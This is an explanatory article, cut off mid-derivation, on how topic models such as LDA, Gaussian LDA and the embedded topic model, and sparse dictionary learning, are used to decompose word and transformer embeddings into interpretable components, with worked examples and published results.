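# Topic models and dictionary learning for decomposing neural embedding spaces

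## Embeddings, topics and dictionaries

Topic models and dictionary learning are families of statistical methods that break data into recurring parts. A topic model describes each document as a blend of themes, where a theme is a list of words with their probabilities. Dictionary learning describes each vector as a sum of a few directions picked from a larger learned set. Both methods are older than most of the neural networks that researchers now apply them to. Topic models descend from latent semantic analysis, a matrix method for document retrieval that Deerwester and colleagues published in 1990. *Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (Blei, Ng and Jordan, 2003) introduced the best-known topic model, LDA. Dictionary learning goes back to Olshausen and Field's 1996 work on sparse codes for natural images.

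The vectors to decompose are embeddings, which are lists of real numbers that a model uses to represent a word, a passage, an image, or a token (a word or piece of a word) in context. Words with similar meanings get similar vectors, which makes embeddings useful to software. They are much less useful to a reader because nothing in the model attaches a meaning to an individual number, such as a value of −0.32 for the seventeenth coordinate of the vector for "river".

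### How co-occurrence becomes a vector

Word embeddings rest on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words in similar contexts have similar meanings. The word2vec software puts it to work with the skip-gram model, which Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, trained to predict the neighbours of each word in running text. Every word w in the vocabulary has two vectors, v(w) for its appearances as the centre word and v′(w) for its appearances as a neighbour. The model's probability that word c turns up near word w is

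p(c | w) = exp(v′(c) · v(w)) / Σᵤ exp(v′(u) · v(w)),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With 10⁵ to 10⁷ words, that sum costs too much to compute at every step. Mikolov and colleagues therefore replaced it with negative sampling. For each pair of words that really occur together, the program draws s noise words at random, and training pushes the inner product up for the real pair and down for the noise pairs. They found 5 to 20 noise words useful on small corpora and as few as 2 to 5 enough on large ones.

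What does this procedure converge to? Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, set the derivative of the objective to zero and solved for the inner product:

v(w) · v′(c) = PMI(w, c) − log s.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of P(w, c) / (P(w)P(c)), the ratio of how often two words occur together to how often they would by chance. So word2vec implicitly factors a table of word pairs, though it never builds one. The equation holds exactly only if the vectors have enough dimensions to reproduce every cell of the table. With a few hundred dimensions, training only approximates the table, and gives frequent pairs more weight than rare ones.

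GloVe starts from the table openly. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, argued that meaning shows up in ratios of co-occurrence probabilities. In their corpus of 6 billion tokens, "solid" was 8.9 times as probable near "ice" as near "steam", while for "gas" the ratio was 0.085. For "water", which goes with both, and "fashion", which goes with neither, it was close to one (1.36 and 0.96). Differences between word vectors should reproduce the logarithms of such ratios, and this leads to a least-squares problem over the counts Nᵢⱼ of word j near word i:

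minimise Σᵢⱼ f(Nᵢⱼ) (wᵢ · w̃ⱼ + bᵢ + b̃ⱼ − log Nᵢⱼ)².

Here w and w̃ are word and context vectors, the b terms account for how common each word is, and the weight f is zero for pairs that never occur together and stops growing once a pair's count reaches 100.

Both methods produce static embeddings, with one vector per word type. Even a polysemous word, one with several senses, gets a single vector, so "tie" has the same vector whether it means a necktie or a drawn match. Contextual embeddings, which BERT and later transformers compute, give one vector per occurrence. These networks revise each token's vector layer by layer, using the vectors of the tokens around it, so "tie" gets different vectors in a football report and a clothing advertisement. Each occurrence also has a separate vector at every layer.

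### Why single coordinates carry no meaning

The word2vec and GloVe objectives depend on the vectors only through inner products. Put the word vectors into the rows of a matrix W and the context vectors into the rows of C, so that WCᵀ holds all the inner products. Now rotate both sets with an orthogonal matrix Q, one for which QQᵀ is the identity:

(WQ)(CQ)ᵀ = WQQᵀCᵀ = WCᵀ.

Rotating the embedding space changes every coordinate but preserves the model's fit to the data and every cosine between words. A rotation of 45 degrees, for example, moves two words at (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). If the first coordinate separated animals from everything else before the rotation, no single coordinate does afterward.

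In practice, random initialisation selects one of these equivalent solutions. *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (Zobnin, 2017) showed that if two training runs yield nearly the same cosines, their word matrices differ by roughly a rotation. Zobnin trained two 100-dimensional models on the Russian Wikipedia with identical settings and compared the 50 words with the highest values and the 50 with the lowest on each coordinate. After each model was rotated onto its principal components, the directions of greatest variance, the leading coordinates of the two runs agreed far better than the original coordinates had. The later components had almost equal variance, so the data could not determine their directions.

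Zobnin scored a coordinate by whether similar words have similar values on it, and proved that rotation doesn't change the total score over all coordinates, so one coordinate's score can rise only if others fall. He left open how well the score matches human judgement. The usual human check is the word-intrusion test. As *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes it, a judge sees five of a component's top words and one word that doesn't belong, and must pick out the latter. The more often judges succeed, the more clearly the component's top words belong together.

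### How LDA generates a document

LDA works on word counts and ignores word order. A topic, in LDA, is a probability distribution over the vocabulary. With K topics and V words, the topics form a K × V matrix β in which every row sums to one. The model is a recipe for producing a document:

1. Draw a topic mixture θ from a Dirichlet distribution with parameters α. The mixture consists of K non-negative weights that sum to one.
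2. For each token, draw a topic z, using the weights in θ as probabilities.
3. Draw the token's word from row z of β.

The Dirichlet distribution is a standard way to generate random sets of proportions. Its density over the topic weights θᵢ is proportional to the product of the terms θᵢ^(αᵢ − 1). When the α values are below one, the density is highest where some weights are close to zero, so a typical document uses a few topics heavily. Large α values make documents that blend all the topics more likely.

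The probability that a token is word v is Σₖ θₖβₖᵥ, the average of the word's probabilities under each topic, weighted by the document's topic mixture. Suppose "school" has probability 0.01 under an arts topic and 0.05 under an education topic. In a document that is 60% arts and 40% education, each token is "school" with probability 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.026. If we represent each token as a vector with a 1 in its word's position and 0s elsewhere, the expected value of that vector is βᵀθ, the transposed topic-word matrix times the topic mixture. The expected word counts for a document of N tokens are Nβᵀθ.

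Fitting the model means inferring the topics and mixtures that probably produced the observed words. The exact calculation is intractable, so Blei and colleagues approximated it by alternating between estimating each document's topic weights with the topics fixed and re-estimating the topics with those weights fixed. They fitted 100 topics to 16,000 newswire articles and obtained word lists such as "new, film, show, music, movie", which they labelled "Arts", and "school, students, schools, education, teachers", which they labelled "Education". In an unseen article about grants from the Hearst Foundation to Lincoln Center, the Metropolitan Opera, the New York Philharmonic and the Juilliard School, four topics accounted for most of the text.

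In the same article, the model assigned the words of the name "William Randolph Hearst Foundation" to several different topics, a weakness that arises because it does not treat neighbouring words as a unit. In a footnote, Blei and colleagues claimed only that topics are useful for representing probability distributions over sets of words.

### The dictionary learning objective

Dictionary learning takes vectors as its data. Let Y be a d × n matrix whose columns are n embeddings of dimension d. The method looks for a dictionary D, a d × m matrix whose columns are directions in the embedding space, and for an m × n matrix X of coefficients:

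minimise ‖Y − DX‖² over D and X, with at most k non-zero entries in each column of X.

The double bars denote the sum of squared entries, so the method minimises the total squared reconstruction error. Each column of D is an atom. Each column of X is the code of one embedding, and the code is sparse because k is small. Atoms usually have length one by convention, since doubling an atom and halving its coefficients would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

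A dictionary is overcomplete when it has more atoms than the embedding has dimensions (m > d). Almost any d directions span the space, so without the limit k, almost any overcomplete dictionary would reconstruct the data perfectly, and its atoms would not describe anything specific to the data. Sparsity makes some dictionaries better than others, because a good dictionary can reconstruct each vector from only a few atoms.

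Sparse codes also avoid the problem with coordinates, because they do not depend on the axes that a training run happens to produce. Applying the same rotation Q to the embeddings Y and the atoms D leaves the error unchanged for the same codes X, since ‖QY − QDX‖ = ‖Y − DX‖. This does not guarantee that a second fit would find the same atoms.

Small values of k still leave a great deal of room. With 1,000 atoms and five per vector, there are more than eight trillion possible sets of five. That is far too many to try one by one, so fitting algorithms approximate. A common variant drops the fixed limit and adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute coefficients. Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, write the objective for one embedding y with non-negative code x in this form, here with D for the dictionary:

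‖y − Dx‖² / (2σ²) + λ Σⱼ xⱼ.

The constant σ² is the assumed noise variance, and λ sets the penalty for using atoms. Sparse autoencoders, neural networks that compute the code in a single pass, developed from this version.

### Two ways to factor a data matrix

Both methods explain a large table by means of components that all items share and weights that belong to each item. In LDA, put the expected counts of each document into a column. The resulting matrix equals βᵀΘ, where each column of Θ is a document's topic mixture times its length. In dictionary learning, Y is approximately DX. The transposed topic matrix stands where the dictionary stands, and the topic mixtures stand where the codes stand. Latent semantic analysis factors a table of words by documents too, with components at right angles to one another and weights that are generally all non-zero. LDA and dictionary learning part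 company in the constraints:

| | LDA | Dictionary learning |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Word counts | Real-valued vectors, including negative entries |
| Shared components | Topics, each a probability distribution over words | Atoms, each a direction in the embedding space |
| Weights for one item | Non-negative, sum to one | At most k non-zero, of any size and, in the basic version, any sign |
| Number of components | Few compared with the vocabulary | Often more than the embedding's dimensions |
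| Criterion of fit | Probability of the observed words | Squared reconstruction error |

A document's topic weights have a fixed total, so gaining weight on one topic means losing it on others. Atom coefficients have no fixed total, and a code with large coefficients describes a longer vector. Atoms with negative coefficients can also cancel part of what other atoms contribute, which topics never do. Girrbach and Akata point out that sparse autoencoders typically have well over 1,000 components, while topic models use far fewer, so an atom tends to be narrower than a topic.

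### Mixture against sum

The two models share a matrix form, but their weights have different meanings. In a mixture, each observation comes from one component and the weights are the probabilities of drawing each component, whereas in a sum, several components contribute to the same observation and the weights are the amounts they contribute.

A mixture model with two equally weighted components at (4, 0) and (0, 4) and a little noise produces points near one or the other. Its mean is (2, 2), where hardly any points fall. A model that sums the components can produce (4, 4) by using both at full strength, but that point has almost no probability under the mixture. If a mixture model gives one vector weights of 0.5 and 0.5, each component is equally likely to have produced it, whereas two equal nonzero coefficients in a dictionary code mean that both atoms are present.

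Whether a topic model can combine several topics in one item can depend on what counts as the observation. The mixture of unigrams, a simpler model with which Blei and colleagues compared LDA, draws one topic for a whole document. LDA instead draws one topic for each token, so a document's word counts, which are sums over its tokens, can combine many topics. An embedding is a single vector with no visible tokens to assign to different topics. A topic model that treats each embedding as one draw from a mixture must therefore assign the whole vector to one component, even if it is uncertain which one. If dictionary learning uses only one atom per vector (k = 1), with the coefficient fixed at one and atoms free to have any length, it becomes k-means clustering, which also assigns each vector to a single group, the one with the nearest centre.

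### Superposition

An embedding is better described as a sum if networks store several meanings in one vector by adding them. This is called superposition when there are more meanings than dimensions. Word vectors gave early evidence of such addition. Mikolov and colleagues found "Volga River" among the four nearest neighbours of the vector for "Russian" plus the vector for "river". Their explanation is that word vectors relate to the logarithms of context probabilities, so adding two vectors multiplies their context distributions, and a word scores highly under the product only if it fits both.

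Image networks show something similar. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) added a vision network's vectors for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball, and the sum was close to the network's vector for a picture of both. Across ten such examples, the match was statistically significant for the network's vectors and absent for the raw pixels. The test is small, but the contrast with pixels suggests that the additivity comes from the network rather than the images.

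Adding meanings is simple when their directions are all at right angles, but a space of d dimensions has room for only d such directions. With more meanings than that, the directions overlap, and reading one meaning picks up traces of others. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this trade-off in networks small enough to understand completely. One network had to pass five input properties of differing importance through two dimensions. When the properties were usually all active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was rarely active, it stored more than two despite the interference, since properties with overlapping directions were seldom active together.

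A coordinate can be unreadable without superposition. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* stresses that a network may have no more meanings than dimensions, and a readable set of axes that differ from its coordinates. A suitable rotation would then be enough to find those axes. Under superposition there are more meanings than dimensions, so no rotation can give each meaning its own axis, and a dictionary needs more atoms than the space has dimensions.

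## LDA fitted to word counts to give interpretable word vectors

One way to get readable word vectors is to build them from a topic model in the first place. LDA learns p(w | k), the probability of word w under topic k, and Bayes' rule turns this around:

p(k | w) = p(w | k) p(k) / Σⱼ p(w | j) p(j),

where p(k) is the share of the corpus that belongs to topic k. For a given word, these K numbers are non-negative and sum to one. They form a vector in which every coordinate comes with its own list of top words. Most rotations would make some entries negative, which a probability can't be, so the axes are not arbitrary in the way that word2vec's are.

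### Collapsed Gibbs sampling

Blei and colleagues fitted LDA by alternating between updating the topic mixtures and updating the topics. *Topics in Semantic Representation* (Griffiths, Steyvers and Tenenbaum, 2007) tested LDA as a model of human word knowledge and fitted it with collapsed Gibbs sampling instead. This method integrates out ("collapses") the topics and mixtures, leaving only a topic label for each token in the corpus, and recovers them from the labels at the end. With K topics and n tokens there are Kⁿ possible labellings, too many to sum over, so the sampler starts from random labels and redraws them one at a time while holding the others fixed.

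To relabel a token of word w in document d, the program first removes that token from all the counts. It then draws a new topic with probabilities

p(topic k) ∝ (n(d, k) + α) · (n(k, w) + β) / (n(k) + Vβ).

Here n(d, k) is the number of tokens in document d with topic k, n(k, w) is the number of tokens of word w with topic k in the corpus, and n(k) is the total number of tokens with topic k in the corpus. V is the vocabulary size. The constants α and β come from Dirichlet priors on the topic mixtures and on the topics, and they keep every probability above zero. This β is a single number, unlike the topic matrix β of the previous section. The first factor is larger for topics that are common in the document, and the fraction for topics in which the word is common.

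Take a token of "bank" in a document whose other tokens include 8 with a finance topic and 2 with a river topic. Across the corpus, "bank" has 30 tokens in the finance topic and 5 in the river topic, and each topic has 1,000 tokens in all. With α = 0.1, β = 0.01 and V = 5,000:

- finance: (8 + 0.1)(30 + 0.01) / (1,000 + 50) = 0.2315
- river: (2 + 0.1)(5 + 0.01) / (1,000 + 50) = 0.0100

Dividing by the sum gives finance a probability of about 0.96. The document alone makes finance 3.9 times as likely as river, and the word alone makes it 6.0 times as likely. If the document had 10 river tokens and no finance tokens, river would get a probability of 0.94, even though "bank" is more strongly associated with finance in the corpus as a whole.

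After many sweeps through the corpus, the labels settle into a pattern. Griffiths and colleagues ran the sampler on a toy collection of 90 documents with an 18-word vocabulary. After 1,600 sweeps, nearly all tokens of "money" had one topic and nearly all tokens of "stream" had another, while each token of "bank" had whichever of the two topics was more common in its document.

The final labels determine each topic's word probabilities, p(w | k) = (n(k, w) + β) / (n(k) + Vβ). In the worked example, "bank" has probability 0.0286 under finance and 0.0048 under river. Since the two topics are equally large, normalizing these probabilities gives the word's vector, (0.86, 0.14).

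### Topics compared with points in a space

Griffiths and colleagues compare this representation with latent semantic analysis (LSA), which represents each word as one point in a space and usually measures the association between two words by the cosine between their points. In their small LSA example, "deposits" fell between the finance words and the oil words. Its position reflects both uses but doesn't show that there are two. In the topic model, "deposits" has a high probability under both the finance topic and the oil topic.

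The other words in a sentence can then indicate which sense is meant. If all the words of a short text share one topic, and all topics are equally likely beforehand, the probability of each topic is proportional to the product of the words' probabilities under it. If "stream" has probability 0.0001 under finance and 0.01 under river, seeing it with "bank" raises the probability of the river topic from 0.14 to about 0.94.

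The same assumption yields a measure of association, the probability of one word given another:

p(w₂ | w₁) = Σₖ p(w₂ | k) p(k | w₁).

*Prediction and Semantic Association* (Griffiths and Steyvers, 2002) proposed that people associate words because they are trying to predict which concepts will come up next. Because the topic probabilities sum to one, a cue word can lower another word's probability as well as raise it. In the 2007 model, "doctor" has a probability of 0.000334 on its own, 0.0071 after "nurse" and 0.000081 after "hockey". The drop after "hockey" fits experiments in which an unrelated word slows people's recognition of the next one.

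The measure also avoids two constraints on cosines. First, a cosine is the same in both directions, but human association often isn't. "Keg" makes people think of "beer" far more often than "beer" makes them think of "keg". Second, the triangle inequality means that two points close to a third can't be far from each other. People associate "asteroid" with "belt" and "belt" with "buckle", but hardly ever "asteroid" with "buckle". A topic model can represent this by putting "belt" in two topics, with "asteroid" in one and "buckle" in the other. In the LSA space, "buckle" had a higher cosine with "asteroid" than "tail", "impact" or "shower" did.

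This counts less against vectors as such than it first appears. The inner product of two LSA vectors, which depends on their lengths as well as their angle, is symmetric but does not obey the triangle inequality. Griffiths and colleagues accept that the problem is the use of the cosine as a measure of association, not the information that LSA extracts. Even for the cosine, the constraint on a pair of words starts to matter only when both have cosines above 0.70 with a third word. Word2vec's skip-gram model defines a conditional probability p(c | w) that need not be symmetric, although its users generally compare words by cosine.

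### Word-association data

The main test used published norms in which people gave the first word that came to mind for each cue. Griffiths and colleagues fitted both models to 37,651 passages from American school and college reading, with a vocabulary of 26,243 words. For each of 4,471 cues, they ranked the other words by each model's measure of association and checked where the word people named most often fell in the ranking.

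| Measure | Median rank of people's first associate | Cues for which it ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Topic model, p(w₂ \| w₁) | 18 | 16.15% |
| LSA, inner product | 28 | 14.23% |
| LSA, cosine | 31 | 11.54% |
| Raw co-occurrence in documents | 50.5 | 10.24% |
| Chance | 2,235.5 | 0.02% |

The topic model had 1,700 topics, while LSA had at most 700 dimensions, the most the computer could handle. Size probably doesn't explain the gap, since LSA's performance on the first associate had levelled off at around 500 dimensions.

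The evidence on asymmetry is weaker, because the topic model did not predict it detectably better than word frequency did. The model predicted the stronger direction for 79.77% of the 38,744 pairs that people associated at least ten times as often in one direction as in the other. Guessing that the more frequent word is the more likely response was right for 79.35%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

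A vocabulary test for learners of English gave a similar result. The best topic model chose the right synonym in 31 of 44 questions (70.5%), and the best LSA cosine did so in 28 (63.6%).

The evidence on polysemy is more specific to topics. Griffiths and colleagues counted the topics each word belonged to and compared this with its number of senses in WordNet, a hand-built lexical database. The rank correlation with the number of senses was 0.508 for topic counts and 0.431 for word frequency, which was below the 95% confidence interval for topics. LSA has no equivalent count because its dimensions have no individual meaning. Griffiths and colleagues add that several topics may share one sense, so a word's number of topics need not equal its number of senses.

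### Words as documents of their neighbours

*Word2Sense* (Panigrahi, Simhadri and Bhattacharyya, 2019) fits LDA to a collection with one document for each word in the vocabulary. The document for "tie" contains every token found within five positions of any "tie" in the corpus, including repeats. LDA then gives "tie" a topic mixture, just as it would for a news article. Panigrahi and colleagues call the topics senses.

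Their corpus combined 2.5 billion tokens of British web text with a billion from Wikipedia, and the vocabulary had 255,434 words. They fitted 3,000 topics with a fast LDA program called WarpLDA. The entire computation, starting from the co-occurrence counts, took five hours on one multicore machine.

Four further steps turn the fitted model into vectors:

1. Add two distributions for each word. One is the topic mixture of its neighbours. The other is p(k | w), which Bayes' rule gives for the word in its role as a neighbour of others.
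2. Merge near-duplicate topics. Without this step, LDA might assign two similar words to two copies of the same topic and make them look unrelated. The program compares topics by Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the difference between two distributions, and clusters them until about 2,250 remain. One merged group consisted of topics about English football clubs.
3. Adjust the weights for how common each merged sense is in the corpus.
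4. Keep the 75 largest weights, set the rest to zero and rescale the vector to sum to one.

The three largest coordinates for "tie" have top words about knots and rope, about shirts and trousers, and about matches and finals. Some coordinates don't correspond to dictionary senses. "Star" has separate coordinates for *Star Trek*, *Star Wars*, astronomy and hotels. The second coordinate for "bat" has words about cigarettes and smuggling, presumably because lowercasing the text turns BAT, the initials of British American Tobacco, into "bat". For "cell", the prison sense ranks tenth, behind several areas of biology. The coordinates thus follow the subjects in which a word appears, and subjects that are common on the web get more coordinates.

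### Refining a vector in context

When a word appears in a particular sentence, most of its coordinates are irrelevant. Panigrahi and colleagues look for new weights ψ that explain the surrounding words while staying close to the word's original weights ψ₀. If aᵢ is the share of word i in the context, they minimise

−Σᵢ aᵢ log(Σₖ ψₖ p(i | k)) + λ KL(ψ, ψ₀).

The first term is small when the chosen senses make the context words probable. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as ψ moves away from ψ₀, and λ scales it. This step uses the topics as they were before merging and keeps 100 weights per word.

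The minimisation starts at ψ₀ and multiplies each weight by a positive factor at every step before rescaling, so a weight that starts at zero stays at zero. Context can shift "tie" from clothing to football, but it can't add a sense that the word's vector lacks. It therefore can't restore a rare sense that the cut-off at 100 weights has removed.

### Scores on similarity and sense tasks

Standard similarity tests correlate a model's scores for word pairs with human ratings. On seven of nine datasets, Word2Sense's interpretable vectors scored slightly below 500-dimensional word2vec vectors that Panigrahi and colleagues trained themselves. Word2Sense's correlation was 0.723 against word2vec's 0.732 on WordSim-353, and 0.772 against 0.780 on MEN. The largest gap was on the Rubenstein–Goodenough pairs, 0.790 against 0.824. Word2Sense did better on rare words, 0.374 against 0.365, and on one test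 of relatedness.

Cutting the vectors to 75 weights lowered average precision from 0.791 to 0.751 on a test of entailment, where a system must recognise that every instance of one word is an instance of another. Word2GM, which represents each word with two Gaussian distributions instead of a point, scored 0.747.

Word-sense induction tests the refined vectors more directly. A system receives short texts that all contain the same ambiguous word and must group them by sense. F-score tends to reward few groups and V-measure many, so a fair comparison needs both. Panigrahi and colleagues compared their results on the SemEval-2010 dataset with published scores for a clustering method by Mu, Bhat and Viswanath from 2017 and a sparse-coding method by Arora and colleagues from 2018:

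| Method | Groups | F-score | V-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Sense in context (λ = 0.01) | 2 | 59.15 | 6.70 |
| | 5 | 47.34 | 13.70 |
| | 6 | 44.70 | 15.00 |
| Mu, Bhat and Viswanath | 2 | 57.14 | 7.10 |
| | 5 | 44.07 | 14.50 |
| Arora and colleagues | 2 | 58.55 | 6.1 |
| | 5 | 46.38 | 11.5 |

Word2Sense beats the sparse-coding method on both scores at both settings. Panigrahi and colleagues claim a considerable margin over the clustering method too, but the clustering method has the higher V-measure when both use the same number of groups. Word2Sense beats it on both scores only when Word2Sense uses six groups and the clustering method uses five, and then by about half a point. The three methods also used different training corpora.

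The last test compared the vectors with people's ratings of how similar two words were, each shown in a sentence. Refining the vectors raised the correlation with the ratings from 0.644 to 0.666, or to 0.670 with a separate λ for pairs that repeat the same word. Word2vec scored 0.651 without using the sentences, so context helps only modestly. An older model that learns several vectors per word scored 0.679. The comparison leaves out BERT. Panigrahi and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors are less accurate than BERT's, but claim that their method needs much less computing power.

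### Dependence on corpus counts

Word2Sense is an alternative to word2vec, but it doesn't explain word2vec's vectors. Its coordinates for "bank" describe how writers use the word in a corpus, and a neural network trained on the same text may store different information. Similar scores on a similarity test can't rule this out, because two models may rank word pairs alike and still organise their dimensions differently.

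LDA models word counts, so it can't take a network's vectors directly as input. It also can't learn a vector for a word without counts, so Panigrahi and colleagues give any word outside their vocabulary equal weight on every sense. Contextual embeddings raise the same problem for every token, since no token has counts of its own. *Word Equations* (Templeton, 2020) instead starts from pretrained word vectors and splits them into sparse sums.

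## Topic models that take embedding vectors as their data

In ordinary LDA, the last step of the generative process draws a word from a topic's table of word probabilities, which can't represent a distribution over real-valued vectors. If each topic is instead a probability density over the embedding space, the last step can draw a vector, and the rest of LDA can stay the same.

### Topics as Gaussians

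Das, Zaheer and Dyer (2015), in *Gaussian LDA for Topic Models with Word Embeddings*, made each topic a multivariate Gaussian. This is a bell-shaped distribution with a mean μₖ, which is its centre, and a covariance matrix Sₖ, which describes its spread in every direction. The data are documents in which a static word2vec vector replaces each word. The model generates them as follows:

1. For each topic k, draw a covariance Sₖ from an inverse Wishart distribution, a standard distribution over covariance matrices. Then draw the mean μₖ from a Gaussian with covariance Sₖ/κ, where the constant κ controls how far the means can spread.
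2. For each document, draw a topic mixture θ from a Dirichlet distribution.
3. For each token, draw a topic z using the weights in θ, then draw the token's vector from the Gaussian with mean μ_z and covariance S_z.

Das and colleagues note that Hu and colleagues had already used the same model in 2012 to index audio recordings. Das and colleagues applied it to word vectors and developed a faster way to fit it.

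They fitted it with collapsed Gibbs sampling, which relabels one token at a time. For a token with vector v in document d, the probabilities are

p(topic k) ∝ (n(d, k) + αₖ) · t(v | topic k).

The first factor is the same as in ordinary LDA and favours topics that are common in the document. The second is the density of v given all the vectors that currently have label k, whereas in ordinary LDA it depends on how often the word has topic k elsewhere. This density is a multivariate t distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian because the topic's mean and covariance are uncertain.

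Each new label changes the covariance of two topics, and recomputing the inverse and determinant of an M × M matrix takes on the order of M³ operations. Das and colleagues stored each covariance as the product of a triangular matrix and its transpose, which a program can update in M² operations. They also drew labels from slightly outdated densities and corrected the error with an accept-or-reject step. Together, these changes made each pass through the data 53 times as fast after the first few passes. Even so, Trinh, Quan and Mai (2019), in *Nested Variational Autoencoder for Topic Modeling on Microtexts with Word Vectors*, considered models of this type too slow for large datasets.

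### Unseen words

Ordinary LDA cannot assign a probability to a word outside its training vocabulary. A model with Gaussian topics can score a new word from its vector, because each topic has a density at every point in the embedding space. Suppose a finance topic is centred at (2, 0) and a river topic at (0, 2), both with variance one in every direction. If the unseen word "lender" has the vector (1.8, 0.3), its squared distances from the centres are 0.13 and 6.13. The finance density is then exp((6.13 − 0.13) / 2) ≈ 20 times the river density. In a document that uses both topics equally, "lender" belongs to finance with probability 0.95.

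Das and colleagues tested this on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts to twenty internet discussion groups. They replaced some words in the test posts with synonyms that did not occur in the corpus. In the first version of the test, they replaced 21,919 of the 188,694 test tokens using a paraphrase database, and in the second they replaced 38,687 using WordNet. A classifier then predicted each post's group from its topic mixture alone. With Gaussian LDA, its accuracy was 44.5% in the first version and 43.5% in the second. With an LDA variant that can add words to its vocabulary but has no information about their meaning, its accuracy was 28.0% and 19.3%.

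The comparison shows that word vectors help with new words, which is unsurprising when the new words are synonyms of the old ones. Das and colleagues did not test a classifier that used the word vectors without a topic model, so we can't tell how much the topics contribute.

### Coherence of the Gaussian topics

Das and colleagues measured topic coherence, or how well a topic's top words belong together, by averaging the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of each topic's top 15 words in Wikipedia articles. Over the nine topics they list for each model, the scores average 1.40 for Gaussian LDA and 0.51 for ordinary LDA. They describe the Gaussian LDA score as 275% higher, but it is 175% higher, or 2.75 times as high.

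They also acknowledge that the measure favours their model, since the word vectors come from Wikipedia too. This bias is nearly inherent in the method, because Levy and Goldberg showed that word2vec's inner products approximate a shifted PMI, so a topic made of neighbouring vectors will tend to have a high PMI score.

A Gaussian LDA topic can be a class of similar words as well as a subject that documents discuss. Gaussian LDA found a topic of personal names, such as "scott", "graham" and "walker", which had the highest coherence of the nine. Names have similar vectors because they occur in similar sentences, even if they never appear in the same document. Ordinary LDA found no topic of names, but it found one about space flight ("nasa", "orbit", "shuttle") that Gaussian LDA missed.

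### Topics as vectors among the words

Two later models keep words as the data and represent each topic by a single vector in the same space as the word vectors. Moody (2016), in *Mixing Dirichlet Topic Models and Word Embeddings to Make lda2vec*, extended word2vec's skip-gram model. To predict the neighbours of a word with vector w, lda2vec adds a vector d for the whole document, and it builds d from K topic vectors:

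c = w + d, where d = p₁t₁ + p₂t₂ + … + p_K t_K.

The weights p form a topic mixture, as in LDA. In a document about airlines, d should resemble the vector for "airline", so "Lufthansa" should be more likely than "France" to appear near "Germany". A topic's top words are those whose vectors are most similar to t.

The objective includes a term that pushes most of a document's weights towards zero. When Moody left it out, the weights spread over all the topics and the topics became incoherent. With the term, average coherence on 20 Newsgroups ranged from 0.547 to 0.567 across eight settings. These scores are on a different scale from those of Das and colleagues, and Moody's table includes no LDA score for comparison.

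The embedded topic model (ETM) stays closer to LDA. Dieng, Ruiz and Blei (2019), in *Topic Modeling in Embedding Spaces*, kept LDA's two draws for each token, a topic and then a word, but computed the topic's word probabilities from vectors:

βₖᵥ = exp(ρᵥ · tₖ) / Σᵤ exp(ρᵤ · tₖ).

Here ρᵥ is the vector of word v, tₖ is the vector of topic k, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The formula is the skip-gram probability with a topic vector in place of the centre word's vector. The model can learn the word vectors along with the topics or use vectors from an existing model.

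The formula makes an ETM topic a direction, whereas a Gaussian topic is a region. For example, if three words have embeddings (1, 0), (2, 0) and (4, 0), a round Gaussian centred at (2, 0) gives the second word the highest density. An ETM topic with t = (2, 0) gives the third word the highest probability, because its inner product with t is 8, compared with 2 and 4 for the first and second.

Dieng and colleagues designed the ETM for large vocabularies. LDA's users normally remove very common and very rare words before fitting it, and its predictions and topics both get worse if they don't. When Dieng and colleagues enlarged the 20 Newsgroups vocabulary from 3,102 to 52,258 words by including rarer ones, the ETM continued to perform well while LDA deteriorated. LDA has few counts to learn from when a word is rare, but in the ETM the word's vector places it near more common words.

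### Clusters of embeddings

A simpler approach is to cluster the embeddings and call each cluster a topic. *Variational Language Concepts for Interpreting Foundation Language Models* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2024) describes two programs that do this with BERT's sentence embeddings. Both reduce the number of dimensions with UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbouring points close together. BERTopic forms the clusters with HDBSCAN, which finds dense groups of points, and CETopic uses k-means. Both programs then describe each cluster with words characteristic of its texts.

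K-means clustering is the limit of a Gaussian mixture in which all the Gaussians are round and have the same variance. As that variance shrinks towards zero, the probability that a point belongs to its nearest centre approaches one.

If one vector represents a whole document, clustering assigns the document a single topic, as in the mixture of unigrams. Representing the document as a mixture of topics requires a vector for each token.

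Wang and colleagues also criticize these programs for working in separate stages. UMAP may discard information before clustering begins, so the clusters may not accurately describe the network's original vectors.

### VALC: an LDA-like model of a transformer's states

Wang and colleagues proposed Variational Language Concepts (VALC), which works directly on a transformer's contextual embeddings, and applied it to BERT. They call its topics concepts. The model is nearly the same as Gaussian LDA, with BERT's embeddings in place of word2vec's vectors. Since BERT's embeddings are contextual, a word like "soft" can have a different concept each time it occurs.

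The new element is a fractional word count. A transformer computes attention weights, which determine how much each token contributes when the network updates another token's vector. BERT puts a special token before every text, and classifiers often use that token's final vector as a summary of the text. VALC takes the attention from this summary token to each word, averages it over the layer's parallel attention units, and rescales it. If aⱼ is the attention to word j and the document has J words, one version of the count is

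wⱼ = J aⱼ / Σᵢ aᵢ.

In a four-word document with attention weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the words count as 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4 occurrences. Wang and colleagues observed that words such as "the" and "a" tend to receive little attention, so these words have little influence on the concepts.

### Deriving VALC's updates

The exact probabilities are intractable, so VALC approximates them. Each word j has probabilities φⱼₖ of belonging to each concept k, and each document has a Dirichlet distribution with parameters γₖ over its possible topic mixtures. Fitting maximises the evidence lower bound, a quantity that can't exceed the log probability of the data. The part of the bound that contains φ is

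Σⱼₖ φⱼₖ (E[log θₖ] + wⱼ log N(eⱼ; μₖ, Sₖ) − log φⱼₖ).

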